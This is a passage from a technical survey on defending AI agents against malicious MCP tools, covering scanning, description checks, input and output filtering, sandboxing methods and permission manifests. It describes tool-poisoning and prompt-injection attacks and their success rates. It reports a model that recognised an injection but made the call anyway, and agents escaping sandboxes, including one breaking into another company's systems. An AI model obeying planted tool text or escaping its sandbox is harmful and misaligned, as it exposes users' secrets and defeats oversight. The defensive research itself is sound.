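A test run can reveal behaviour that is hard to find in the code. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants unique marker strings where a tool might find them. It puts one in the environment settings, where servers often keep their keys, another in a file, and others in the arguments of the test calls. It then starts the server, requests its tool list, calls some of the tools and searches the results for the markers. If the marker from the environment appears in a result, the tool has passed the model a value that could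 have been a secret.

In a laboratory test with 30 small programs, the method correctly flagged 16 and correctly cleared 12, with no false alarms. The two it missed imitated malware contacting its operator. These misses are worrying, and they follow from the method's design, which mainly checks what a tool returns and does not fully monitor the network.

Real servers were much harder to test. Of 91 popular repositories, only 35 completed a first scan, and most of the others failed to build or start. A deeper pass worked on 33 of the 35, and markers appeared in the output of 12. Some of these cases were harmless, because a tool may repeat its input in an error message. The pass also found network activity in four repositories whose tool descriptions did not indicate it.

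Tan and colleagues state that a clean run does not prove that a tool is safe. Their program recognises markers in a few simple encodings but misses markers that are encrypted or compressed. It also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest destructive actions, such as deleting or installing, which may be the ones a user most wants to test. Testing most servers means running untrusted code directly on a machine, so Tan and colleagues recommend running the test in an operating-system sandbox.

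### Checking descriptions before the model reads them

A tool's description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool. *Jumping the line*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a description that claims the user's computer runs an unusual operating system where every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is actually a command that opens the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tested added the prefix to commands they sent through other tools. Requiring approval for each call to the malicious tool would not have helped, because the model never called it.

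The check therefore has to come between the server and the model's context. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a wrapper, mcp-context-protector, that does this. The host connects to the wrapper as if it were an ordinary MCP server, and the wrapper relays messages between the host and the real server. At first it blocks everything, including the descriptions. The user reads and approves the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions in a separate program, and the wrapper stores the approved text. If a tool's description or parameters later change, the wrapper withholds that tool until the user approves it again. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

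This reliably keeps unapproved descriptions away from the model, but it keeps out hostile ones only if the person reading them recognises them, and people may not be good at this. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies by Song and colleagues in which participants had widespread difficulty recognising malicious servers. Trail of Bits warns of alert fatigue where servers change often, and suggests that organisations have security engineers review changes centrally.

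Overt poisoning seems to be rare in public listings. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, but it could extract tool definitions from only about a third of the repositories, and its patterns would miss disguised instructions.

### Tool poisoning across twelve frameworks

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often poisoned tools succeed when nothing filters them. The tests covered eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and direct use of OpenAI's API. Combining these 12 set-ups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios gave 9,720 runs.

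In each run, the agent had access to a malicious server and an honest one with five tools for files and web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder. The user asked for something harmless, while the malicious server's text was meant to make the agent read the secret or send it to an address the researchers monitored.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%), counting any run in which the agent carried out the attacker's call. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in 255 runs (2.8%), and in another 487 the agent contacted that address without sending the secret. Most of the remaining calls went to stand-in tools that recorded the request but transmitted nothing. The 2.8% figure therefore underestimates the danger, because a real attacker's tools would have worked.

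The choice of model mattered most, with attack success rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Only ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. The low rates apply to these 45 scenarios, which all build on published techniques and were the same for every model. Some models may have been trained on similar attacks, and an attacker who tailored a description to one model might succeed more often.

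None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and one, smolagents, reached 34.4%. The two lowest rates were by-products of other design choices:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied an honest tool's name. Without the 250 runs that ended this way, its rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the others.
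- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing requests that the poisoned text asked for. The models still attempted them, so Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as a hardened framework.

They also built a scanner that checks descriptions for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Most of these false alarms came from descriptions that had good reason to mention another tool, such as to recommend it for a different kind of file. Servers in Zha and colleagues' collection have about nine tools on average, so somebody who installed ten such servers could expect around six false alarms.

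Shaikh and Montaruli ran the scanner only on the texts and did not repeat the attacks with it switched on, so its effect on the 22.9% is unknown. The share of scenarios it rejects is a poor estimate of that effect, because some scenarios succeed much more often than others. The scenarios it missed included instructions in foreign languages, and Chinese or German text that presented the theft as a compliance duty succeeded 66% of the time. It also missed instructions in invisible characters, but those never worked on any model.

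Trained classifiers may do better than fixed patterns. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports good results from models that classify a description by its whole context, and finds no single feature that identifies a malicious one. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered design in which pattern matching, which takes little compute, runs first. A trained classifier then examines what the patterns let through, and a language model helps decide the uncertain cases.

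It is not clear who should run such checks. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problems they found to four organisations in five submissions, and all five were rejected. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

### Arguments that are valid and harmful

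If a poisoned description gets through, the next chance to stop the attack is the call itself. A tool that uploads a file might have this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["path"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A program that enforces the schema will reject a call with no path, a number in place of the path, or an extra field. It will accept this:

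```json
{ "path": "/home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519" }
```

The path is a short piece of text, as the schema requires, but it points to Alice's private login key. The browser chain that Zha and colleagues found relied on this kind of argument.

A useful rule must specify which files the tool may upload, for example only those in Alice's project folder. A path can start with the name of the project folder and then lead out of it with "..", so the program must work out the real location before comparing it with the rule. For an email tool, no rule about the form of the input would be enough, because an attacker's address is as well formed as a colleague's. The host would need to check the address against the people Alice meant to write to.

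Protection against a malicious tool requires input rules that the host or the user sets. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, which protects an honest server from bad requests. But a malicious server can skip this check, and it also supplies the schema that inputs are checked against. A host could, for instance, limit the location sent to a weather tool to 60 characters, which is too short for a private key, although an attacker could still spread the key over several calls.

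Some software skips even basic schema validation. In one of their reports to LangChain, Shaikh and Montaruli described a function that silently bypassed schema validation for all MCP tools. LangChain closed the report as intended behaviour. Newer versions of MCP allow more expressive schemas, but Model Context Protocol warns that older clients may fail to validate them.

### Filtering results

A tool can also declare a schema for its results, although Model Context Protocol (2025) makes this optional. Strict types leave less room for hidden instructions. If a weather tool may return only a number and one of ten fixed words, such as "sunny" or "rain", a sentence addressed to the model will fail the check. The host would have to require strict types, since a malicious author would choose a looser schema. Tools that fetch web pages or read email still have to return free text, which can contain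 hidden instructions.

Free text needs a filter that analyses its meaning. The Trail of Bits wrapper can send every result to a guardrail, a separate system that checks for prompt injection. If the guardrail flags a result, the wrapper quarantines it and sends the host an error message instead. The user can read the result and release it if the alarm was false. The wrapper can also reveal terminal control codes that attackers use to hide text from a person reading the screen. Trail of Bits published no figures on how many attacks the guardrail catches.

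The wrapper receives only the messages between the host and one server, so it cannot check whether a call fits what the user asked for. A filter that does this has to be part of the host. Searching for instructions also doesn't catch false information. The currency tool mentioned earlier uses the wrong exchange rate, but its result is an ordinary number that contains no instructions.

### Hostile behaviour that validation misses

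A malicious tool can pass all four checks if it waits before acting. It might behave normally until a certain date, or until it finds a particular company's files on the machine. Tan and colleagues' first scans took a median of 3.2 seconds, and a tool that does nothing harmful for a day would pass a test of any practical length. A reviewer might find the dormant code in the source, but not if the tool downloads it later.

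Remote servers can avoid inspection more easily because the user never has their code. Model Context Protocol (2026) also lets a server vary its tool list according to the caller's authorisation, so a scanner with its own account may receive a different list from the user's. Kraishan could not obtain source code for a third of the servers in the public registry.

Validation also has trouble with harm that looks like normal work. An email tool needs to read messages and contact a mail server, and it can use the same functions and connection to forward one message in a thousand to the tool's author. The model's arguments are still correct, and the tool still correctly reports that the message has been sent.

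## How a sandbox confines a tool

A running program can work on data in its own memory, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware. To reach files, network connections or other programs, a program must make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do something on its behalf. The processor enforces this, so a program cannot bypass the kernel and access the disk or network directly.

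A hostile tool has to ask the kernel to open a file before it can steal the file's contents, just as any other program has to ask before reading it, and the kernel can refuse regardless of what the tool's author intended.

### Two requests by a hostile tool

Suppose Alice's weather tool is hostile and runs on Linux. Her host application has confined it with two kernel features: seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which restricts access to files and network ports. The tool may read the system's libraries and its own program folder, and it may make outgoing connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

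The tool first tries to read Alice's private login key:

1. It makes the system call for opening a file. The call consists of a number that identifies it and some arguments, one of which is the place in memory where the tool has written the file's path.
2. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, a short program that examines the number and the arguments. The filter allows the call, because nearly every program has to open files.
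3. The kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions. The tool runs under Alice's account and Alice owns the key, so this check passes too.
4. Landlock looks for a rule that grants read access to the key or to a folder above it. There is none, so the kernel returns a "permission denied" error and the tool gets nothing from the file.

Seccomp could not have made the decision in step 4. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that a filter cannot follow a pointer to the memory that holds the path. This restriction is deliberate, because another part of the program might otherwise change the path after the check and before the kernel opened the file. The documentation also says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a component for people who build sandboxes.

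The tool then tries to connect to an unknown server on port 443. The destination address is also in memory, so the seccomp filter can't check it. Landlock can't either, because its network rules specify ports, not hosts (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A rule that opens port 443 for the weather service opens it for every server on the internet, so this connection would succeed.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that closes this gap with a supervisor, a separate program that runs outside the sandbox. The seccomp filter refers each connection request to the supervisor, and the kernel pauses the tool until the supervisor responds. The supervisor copies the destination address and compares it with an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations the tool may contact. It then either returns an error or makes the connection for the tool. Because the supervisor uses its own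 copy of the address, the tool cannot swap in a different one after the check.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of this kind, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a server not on the list. Sandlock allowed or refused each request as its policy required. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they did not include attempts to break the kernel or the supervisor.

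### System-call filters and access rules

A seccomp filter can allow a system call, log it, return an error, refer it to a supervisor or end the program. If a program has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. Programs that the tool starts inherit its filters, so it can't escape them by launching a helper.

Seccomp is mainly used to block access to rarely needed parts of the kernel, since any of them might contain a bug. A weather tool, for example, has no reason to mount disks or load new code into the kernel. Filters are easy to get wrong, though. The same number can stand for different calls under different calling conventions, so a filter that checks only the number may allow the wrong call. gVisor's introduction to its security adds that some calls are too broad to filter well. It may be impossible to write a safe filter for a program that needs ioctl, the all-purpose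 device-control call.

Landlock has a similar one-way design. Any program can restrict itself without administrator rights, and its children inherit the restrictions. Salaün notes that a restricted program can add restrictions but never remove them. A host application can therefore start a process, restrict it, and only then load the tool's code.

AppArmor is another Linux feature that enforces access rules in the kernel, but an administrator normally has to install its profiles. On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job, and Anthropic uses it to confine its coding agent, Claude Code.

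With all of these techniques, the tool still shares the host's kernel. It also shares the machine's list of running programs and its local services, unless a rule blocks access to them.

### Containers and bubblewrap

A container usually protects Alice's key by leaving it out rather than by forbidding access to it. Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine, with separate files, process lists and network connections. The host chooses which folders to mount, or make visible inside the container. If it hasn't mounted Alice's home folder, a request to open her key fails because the path does not exist.

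A new network namespace has no outside connection until somebody adds one, so the second request can fail in the same way. But Docker, the best-known container system, adds one by default, so an ordinary Docker container can contact any server unless its owner changes this.

Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces for a single command, without the disk image that a container needs. Wang and Zheng point out that it has no rules for individual network hosts, so it needs a proxy or supervisor to restrict a tool to one server.

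Containers hide files and processes, but every container on a machine makes its system calls to the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) states that a kernel bug in one container therefore affects all of them.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the tool and the host. This substitute kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements much of Linux. When the tool makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. If the tool requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and the host's kernel plays no part.

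A request to open Alice's key also goes to the Sentry, which looks for it among the files that the sandbox's configuration exposes. A helper process called the Gofer fetches those files from the host. The Sentry makes some system calls of its own, but seccomp and namespaces restrict it tightly.

According to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to break out, and the two share no code. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. These are the project's own arguments for its design, and the Sentry may still have bugs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

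Some sharing also remains below the level of system calls. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) notes that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, so two sandboxes that use the same file can share some state. gVisor does not prevent attacks that infer secrets from the timing of a shared processor either.

A program running in gVisor can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry, gVisor's substitute kernel, lacks. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) says that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker for this reason.

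### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the tool its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, which runs on simulated hardware and handles the tool's system calls. Even if the tool takes full control of the guest kernel, it can reach only the virtual devices provided by the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Alice's key isn't on the virtual disk, and the virtual network card leads only where the host has connected it.

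The hypervisor and its virtual devices then become the main target for an attacker, so a simpler set of devices leaves less to attack. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down for this purpose and for speed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built one called Firecracker whose only devices are a network card, a disk and a keyboard with one button. According to slides from AWS (2020), Firecracker has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU, a general-purpose emulator.

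*Tracekit Box* runs every agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine. One reason it gives is that the host can choose exactly which communication channels to offer the guest. The tool and the host still share the physical processor and any folder that the host mounts inside the virtual machine.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the runtime supplies. If the runtime supplies no function for opening files, the hostile weather tool can't even request Alice's key. If the runtime does supply one, that function has to check each path.

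The runtime's own code enforces the boundary here. The runtime is usually an ordinary process on the host, so a bug in it could expose everything that process can reach. A cautious operator would therefore also confine the runtime with seccomp and Landlock.

Developers have to compile their tools for WebAssembly, which is a serious obstacle for existing MCP servers. Many are written in Python or JavaScript and need an interpreter that runs on WebAssembly. Some also depend on libraries that need a normal operating system.

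### Strength, speed and compatibility

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in a kernel the tool shares with the host, in a language runtime, or between two separate kernels. He considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that comparing microVMs with Seatbelt is harder and depends on the threat model. A narrow Seatbelt policy might well protect Alice's files better than a virtual machine with her whole home folder mounted.

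Several studies have measured what the techniques cost:

- *Nanvix* (2026) timed how long a small web server took to start and send its first reply, and how long later replies took.
- *Kirin* (2026) compared WebAssembly with Docker on six small web services.
- *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper promoting a product called Edera that runs containers in virtual machines, compared it with Docker.
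- *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead in a healthcare company's agent system.
- Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command and measured the throughput of Redis, a widely used database.

| Technique | What would let a tool break out | Start-up time | Running cost | Compatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlock and seccomp | A flaw in the host's kernel | 6 ms (Wang and Zheng) | No measurable loss of Redis throughput (Wang and Zheng) | Ordinary Linux programs, once they have access to the folders they need |
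| Docker container | A flaw in the host's kernel | 339 ms (*Kirin*); 380 ms (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | About 24% lower Redis throughput (Wang and Zheng) | Most Linux programs |
| gVisor | Flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel | 161 ms (*Nanvix*) | Replies take 3.2 times as long as without a sandbox (*Nanvix*); 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads (*Caging the Agents*) | Fewer programs than Docker |
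| Firecracker microVM | A flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot (*Nanvix*) | Replies take twice as long as without a sandbox (*Nanvix*) | Most Linux programs, but no graphics processors |
| WebAssembly | A flaw in the runtime | 85 ms (*Kirin*) | 32–72% lower throughput than Docker on heavy computation (*Kirin*) | Only programs compiled for it |

Start-up times from different studies are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different machines and defined start-up differently. For example, AWS gives a start-up time of under 125 ms for Firecracker, while the 1,055 ms in *Nanvix* also covers setting up the network, starting the web server and answering a request. Using a snapshot, a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already started, removes most of that delay. None of these studies timed Seatbelt or AppArmor. Wang and Zheng give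 a figure of about 30 ms for bubblewrap, but they did not measure it in their own tests.

gVisor's median start time in *Nanvix* was 161 ms, but the slowest 1% of its starts took about 1.2 seconds or longer. Firecracker's 99th-percentile start time was shorter.

Start-up time matters more when the sandbox starts often. An MCP server typically starts once and then handles many calls, so a one-second delay is barely noticeable. A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Firecracker machine from scratch for each command would take more than half of every minute.

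How much a sandbox slows a tool depends on how often the tool crosses the sandbox's boundary. Pure calculation is nearly as fast inside a virtual machine as outside it. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Edera was about 2% slower than Docker on a processor benchmark but 42% slower at creating new processes, which requires the kernel. gVisor likewise does worst on programs that make many system calls. WebAssembly shows the reverse pattern, with almost twice Docker's throughput for reading a file but far less for multiplying matrices.

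For most agent tools, these overheads are small compared with the language model's response time. *Caging the Agents* found that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. Inconvenience is probably a bigger obstacle than speed. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mainly from his professional and university circles, and fewer than 40% of those who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

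### Default denial and file access

A sandbox should refuse everything that its policy does not explicitly allow. If it only blocks a list of forbidden files, it leaves Alice's passwords unprotected when she installs a program that stores them somewhere not on the list.

Landlock denies by default only the kinds of access that a policy is set to handle. If a policy handles reading and writing files but not network connections, the tool can still use the network freely. The kinds of access a policy can handle also depend on the kernel version. Landlock added rules for UDP, a network protocol often used for name lookups and video calls, in version 10 of its interface. The Linux 6.18 kernel in Wang and Zheng's tests provides version 7, so Sandlock's supervisor has to handle UDP.

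Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and carry on without the rest. Sandlock instead refuses to start if Landlock is older than version 6. Salaün's approach suits a developer who wants to limit the damage from bugs in a trusted program that has to run on many machines. For an untrusted tool, refusing to start seems safer, because otherwise the user may rely on a limit that isn't there.

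A tool should have access only to the files it needs. The weather tool needs its own program files, the system's libraries and perhaps one temporary folder. Most of these can be read-only. Salaün advises granting access to specific folders, such as a read-only documents folder and a writable temporary one, instead of making the whole home folder readable.

Narrow rules cause some failures at first. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified Python, Node and common build tools in Sandlock, but had to grant access to the temporary folders each one used. They have not yet tested a wide range of agent tools.

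### The network proxy and its allowlist

A proxy is a program that makes network connections for others. With a proxy outside the sandbox, a connection works like this:

1. The host starts the tool with no network access except a channel to the proxy.
2. The tool sends the proxy the name and port of the server it wants to contact.
3. The proxy looks for them on the allowlist. If they are missing, it refuses the connection and can record the attempt.
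4. If they are present, the proxy finds the server's address, opens the connection and passes data in both directions.

Many programs use a proxy because of a setting, which a hostile tool can ignore. Abdollahi and colleagues describe how OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for agents, prevents this. Seccomp intercepts every network call the agent makes, and a small process forwards it to a supervisor. The supervisor runs separately, for example in another container, and an outer barrier blocks every network path except the one to the supervisor.

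An allowlist of names is usually more precise than one of numerical addresses, because many unrelated websites can share an address. However, whoever controls a name can point it to a different address after the sandbox has checked it. Sandlock guards against this by looking up each permitted name once at the start and keeping the result. It also doesn't accept wildcards, which would allow every server under a company's domain.

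Encryption limits what a proxy can check. On an ordinary encrypted connection, the proxy can identify the server a tool contacts but can't read the requests, so it can't allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads. Sandlock can enforce rules on the type of request and the page if the tool accepts a certificate issued by the sandbox. The proxy then decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again. However, an attacker who took over the proxy could read everything the tool sends. Even with a correct allowlist, a malicious tool could still send stolen data to a permitted server.

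Checking each message adds a small delay. When Sandlock's supervisor handled every message between two local programs, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. A request to a language model takes thousands of times longer.

### Resource limits

A tool can also do harm by using up the machine's memory, processor time or disk space, or by starting so many processes that nothing else can run. Containers limit these resources through control groups, a kernel feature that counts what a set of processes uses.

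Sandlock's supervisor enforces limits by counting requests for memory and new processes. It doesn't use control groups because they often need administrator rights. In the tests, it refused to start processes beyond the limit and ended a program that exceeded its memory limit. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for accidents, but recommend control groups against an attacker who looks for ways around the count.

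Limits of this kind don't stop all interference between programs that share a kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program alongside up to seven others that used memory heavily. The program slowed down in an ordinary container and in gVisor because it had to wait for parts of the host's kernel that only one process can use at a time. It was unaffected in a Firecracker virtual machine, where it had received its memory at startup.

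### A clean environment and credentials outside the sandbox

A new process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, which on a developer's machine often include keys for cloud services. File rules don't protect these keys, because they are already in the tool's memory when it starts. The host should therefore give each tool a new environment containing only the variables it needs.

The tool may also inherit files that its parent had already opened. The kernel generally checks permission when a program opens a file, not at each later read, so the host should close such files before the tool starts.

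The weather tool still needs to use its one legitimate credential, the key for the weather service. The host can leave this key with the supervisor instead of putting it in the environment, where local MCP servers usually expect it. The tool sends its request without the key, the supervisor checks the destination and adds the key, and the weather service receives a normal request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for this approach on the grounds that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't be stolen from it.

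The supervisor must change the request, so for encrypted traffic it needs the same kind of decryption as a proxy that checks individual pages. Support for the method also seems to vary or be changing quickly. In October 2026, *Tracekit Box* stated that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenShell did not let agents use credentials kept outside the sandbox, but a month later Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that OpenShell's supervisor adds credentials to requests.

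While it runs, the tool can still use the key through the supervisor. This hardly matters for a weather service, but a hostile email tool could send any message the supervisor's rules allow. Because the key stays outside the sandbox, however, the attacker loses access to it when the host stops the tool.

### Flaws in the kernel and the hypervisor

If a sandbox shares the host's kernel, one serious kernel bug can defeat every rule described above, because the kernel both carries out the tool's requests and enforces the limits on them. Dirty COW, a Linux flaw made public in 2016, let ordinary programs write to files they were only allowed to read. A seccomp filter helps if it blocks the calls that lead to the faulty code, but it can't block calls that the tool needs.

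Separate kernels make escape harder but not impossible. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which AI agents escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and configuration mistakes. Prasakis describes an OpenAI agent that found and combined several vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In these cases the agent itself was the attacker, a situation outside the threat model used here. But the author of a malicious tool could use a capable model to look for the same kinds of flaw, so a sandbox needs to receive security updates promptly.

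Placing the supervisor where a successful escape won't reach it also helps. If the tool and the supervisor share a kernel, a tool that takes over the kernel can change its own policy and delete the records. Abdollahi and colleagues put the tool and the supervisor in separate, hardware-isolated virtual machines, so that the supervisor's rules still apply after the agent has taken over its own kernel. In their prototype on a small development board, the separation reduced throughput between the two virtual machines by 51–70%. They argue that this loss would have little effect on typical agent tasks.

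### Privileged services on the same machine

A tool doesn't need to escape the sandbox if it can contact a program outside that will act on its behalf. gVisor's security documentation gives the example of an exploitable service on the host that the container can reach over the network. Suppose Alice's machine runs a database that accepts any local connection without a password. If the weather tool can connect to the database, it can read the data even though the sandbox is working as configured.

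Services that manage containers are especially dangerous to expose, because they usually run with administrator rights and can open any file on the machine. A tool that reached such a service could use it as a confused deputy, getting it to open files the tool cannot open itself.

Programs on Linux often contact local services through special files called sockets. Landlock could not restrict connections to sockets with a file path before version 9 of its interface, so on older kernels a policy that looks strict may still allow these connections. A separate network namespace doesn't block them either if the host mounts the socket's folder inside the sandbox. Defenders should list the services a tool can reach as carefully as the files.

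### Careless mounts

Even the strongest virtual machine cannot protect a folder that the host has mounted inside it with full access. Defaults chosen for convenience can also grant broad access. For example, gVisor has a command for quick trials that lets the sandbox read every file on the host, and gVisor's documentation advises security testers to use a different set-up.

Symbolic links, files that point to another location, can lead out of a permitted folder just as ".." can in a path. Anthropic recommends that path-checking software follow these links before comparing the location with the policy. Many containers combine several layers of files into one visible folder, and Salaün warns that a Landlock rule on one layer does not apply to the combined folder.

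An attack can also get out of the sandbox through a writable folder. Many development programs read settings from the project they are working on, and some settings name commands to run. Claude Code ran such commands from a project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the folder, until Anthropic fixed the problem. If a confined tool can write to such a file, a program outside the sandbox may later run the tool's commands with Alice's full permissions.

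Mounting settings files as read-only closes that path. Sandlock can keep a tool's changes to other files separate from the originals, so that Alice or her host application can inspect the changes before accepting or discarding them. This protects her only if she or the application notices a harmful change.

### Mistakes in the surrounding software

The newest and least tested part of a sandbox is often the software that connects it to everything else. Anthropic reports that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. This is one company's experience, but a plausible explanation is that attackers and researchers have examined the widely used components for years, whereas only a few people may have reviewed a custom proxy.

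## Choosing each tool's permissions and where to place the sandbox

A sandbox enforces whatever policy somebody gives it. The policy for a weather tool is easy to write, but the permissions that many other tools need are less obvious, and a user who installs ten servers is unlikely to work out ten policies by hand. Somebody also has to decide whether each server gets its own sandbox or shares one with the others.

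### Manifests in AgentBound

AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, borrows its approach from Android. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a file that describes the server's purpose in plain English and lists the permissions it needs, chosen from a fixed set of 18. The set covers files, environment variables, running commands, network connections, devices such as the camera, and a few other things such as the clipboard. To choose the set, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from published research, matched them to Android permissions, and dropped or merged the permissions that made little sense on a desktop computer.

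A simplified manifest for a maps server might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Looks up places and routes with Google Maps",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
  ]
}
```

The first capability is for outgoing connections, and the second is for reading environment variables, from which the server reads the user's Google Maps key. Both are general, so the host must turn them into specific permissions before the server starts. Here, the user would approve connections to maps.googleapis.com and access to one variable. The server's developer can write permissions that never change, such as access to this address, into the manifest, but permissions that vary, such as access to the folder for today's project, need consent on each run. If the agent requests something outside the declared capabilities, AgentBound aborts the run.

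AgentBound starts each server in its own Docker container, with access only to what the manifest declares and the user approves. It mounts approved folders, passes in approved variables one by one, and uses a firewall to limit network destinations. Finer control of the camera, location and clipboard would need an additional trusted program on the host, which the prototype lacks.

### The altered Google Maps server

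One server that Bühler and colleagues tested comes from Song and colleagues' public collection of attacks. It is a copy of a legitimate Google Maps server in which the function that looks up a place's details has been changed. The function first stores the real host name, maps.googleapis.com, then replaces it with 35.34.36.78, an address it builds from two lists of character codes. A simple search for suspicious addresses would miss this one because it never appears as text in the code.

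With the manifest above, the attack goes as follows:

1. The user approves connections to maps.googleapis.com and access to the Google Maps key.
2. AgentBound starts a container that holds none of the user's files and installs the server's package in it.
3. It looks up the numerical addresses of maps.googleapis.com, adds a firewall rule for each, and blocks all other outgoing traffic.
4. The model asks for details of a restaurant. The altered function runs and tries to contact 35.34.36.78.
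5. The firewall has no rule for that address and blocks the connection, so the request never reaches the attacker.

The user loses the restaurant's details, but the tool cannot send data to the attacker's address or download malware from it, even if nobody has noticed that the code changed.

However, the order of steps 2 and 3 leaves a gap. Package managers can let a package run its own scripts during installation, when the network is still open. A hostile script could access only what the user had granted to the server, but that may include the Google Maps key. Installing the package in a separate container without any secrets would close the gap.

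### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

Bühler and colleagues also wrote a server that tries to steal the user's private login key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't open the key file.

They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers, four from Song and colleagues' collection and ten from a public set of security exercises.

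| Type of attack | Stopped | Not stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on or through the server's own code | 4, including the altered Google Maps server and a similar weather server | 2, including a WeChat server open to database injection |
| Tool poisoning | 2 | 0 |
| Rug pull | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 2 |
| Puppet attack | 0 | 1 |

The remaining server combined several attacks, and the outcome depended on which one ran. Bühler and colleagues report nine stopped attacks in total and seem to count this server among them.

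The puppet attack used a server that tells the time. Its description instructs the model to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to an address the attacker chose. The time server doesn't need to contact anyone. The model passes the attacker's address to a legitimate wallet tool, which makes the transfer through a service it is allowed to use. The WeChat server attack got past the sandbox for a similar reason. The server needs its database to work, so the sandbox has to allow database queries, including the attacker's.

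AgentBound stopped both tool-poisoning attacks because it confines legitimate tools as well as malicious ones. A sandbox lets a poisoned description through as ordinary text, but it can restrict what the tools do if the model follows it. In Bühler and colleagues' example of an agent that writes documentation, a poisoned description contains instructions to overwrite every source file after reading it and to send the contents to malicious.org with the web-fetching tool. Even if the model follows them, both attempts fail because the file server has read-only access to the source code and the web-fetching server can contact only the documentation site. The attack could still damage the README file, which the file server needs permission to change.

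These results depend on good policies. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten exercise servers by hand during testing, and a tester gave the consent. For the other four servers, they used manifests generated from their honest versions. The experiment therefore shows that AgentBound can enforce a suitable policy, but not how often ordinary users would end up with one.

### How accurate the generated manifests were

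Few existing servers have a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. A language model drafts a manifest five times from a server's code and documentation, and a second model merges the drafts. They ran the generator on 296 of the most popular servers in the PulseMCP directory. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the manifests, reading environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%.

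Of the 96 manifests sent to the servers' developers for review, 71 got no reply. Developers accepted 17 as correct, rejected four, and were still discussing the other four when the paper appeared. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is 17 out of the 21 manifests that received a verdict. With so few verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 92%. The developers who replied also may not be typical. Some corrections concerned permissions that were too broad, such as when one developer pointed out that the server only used web services and did not need to read files.

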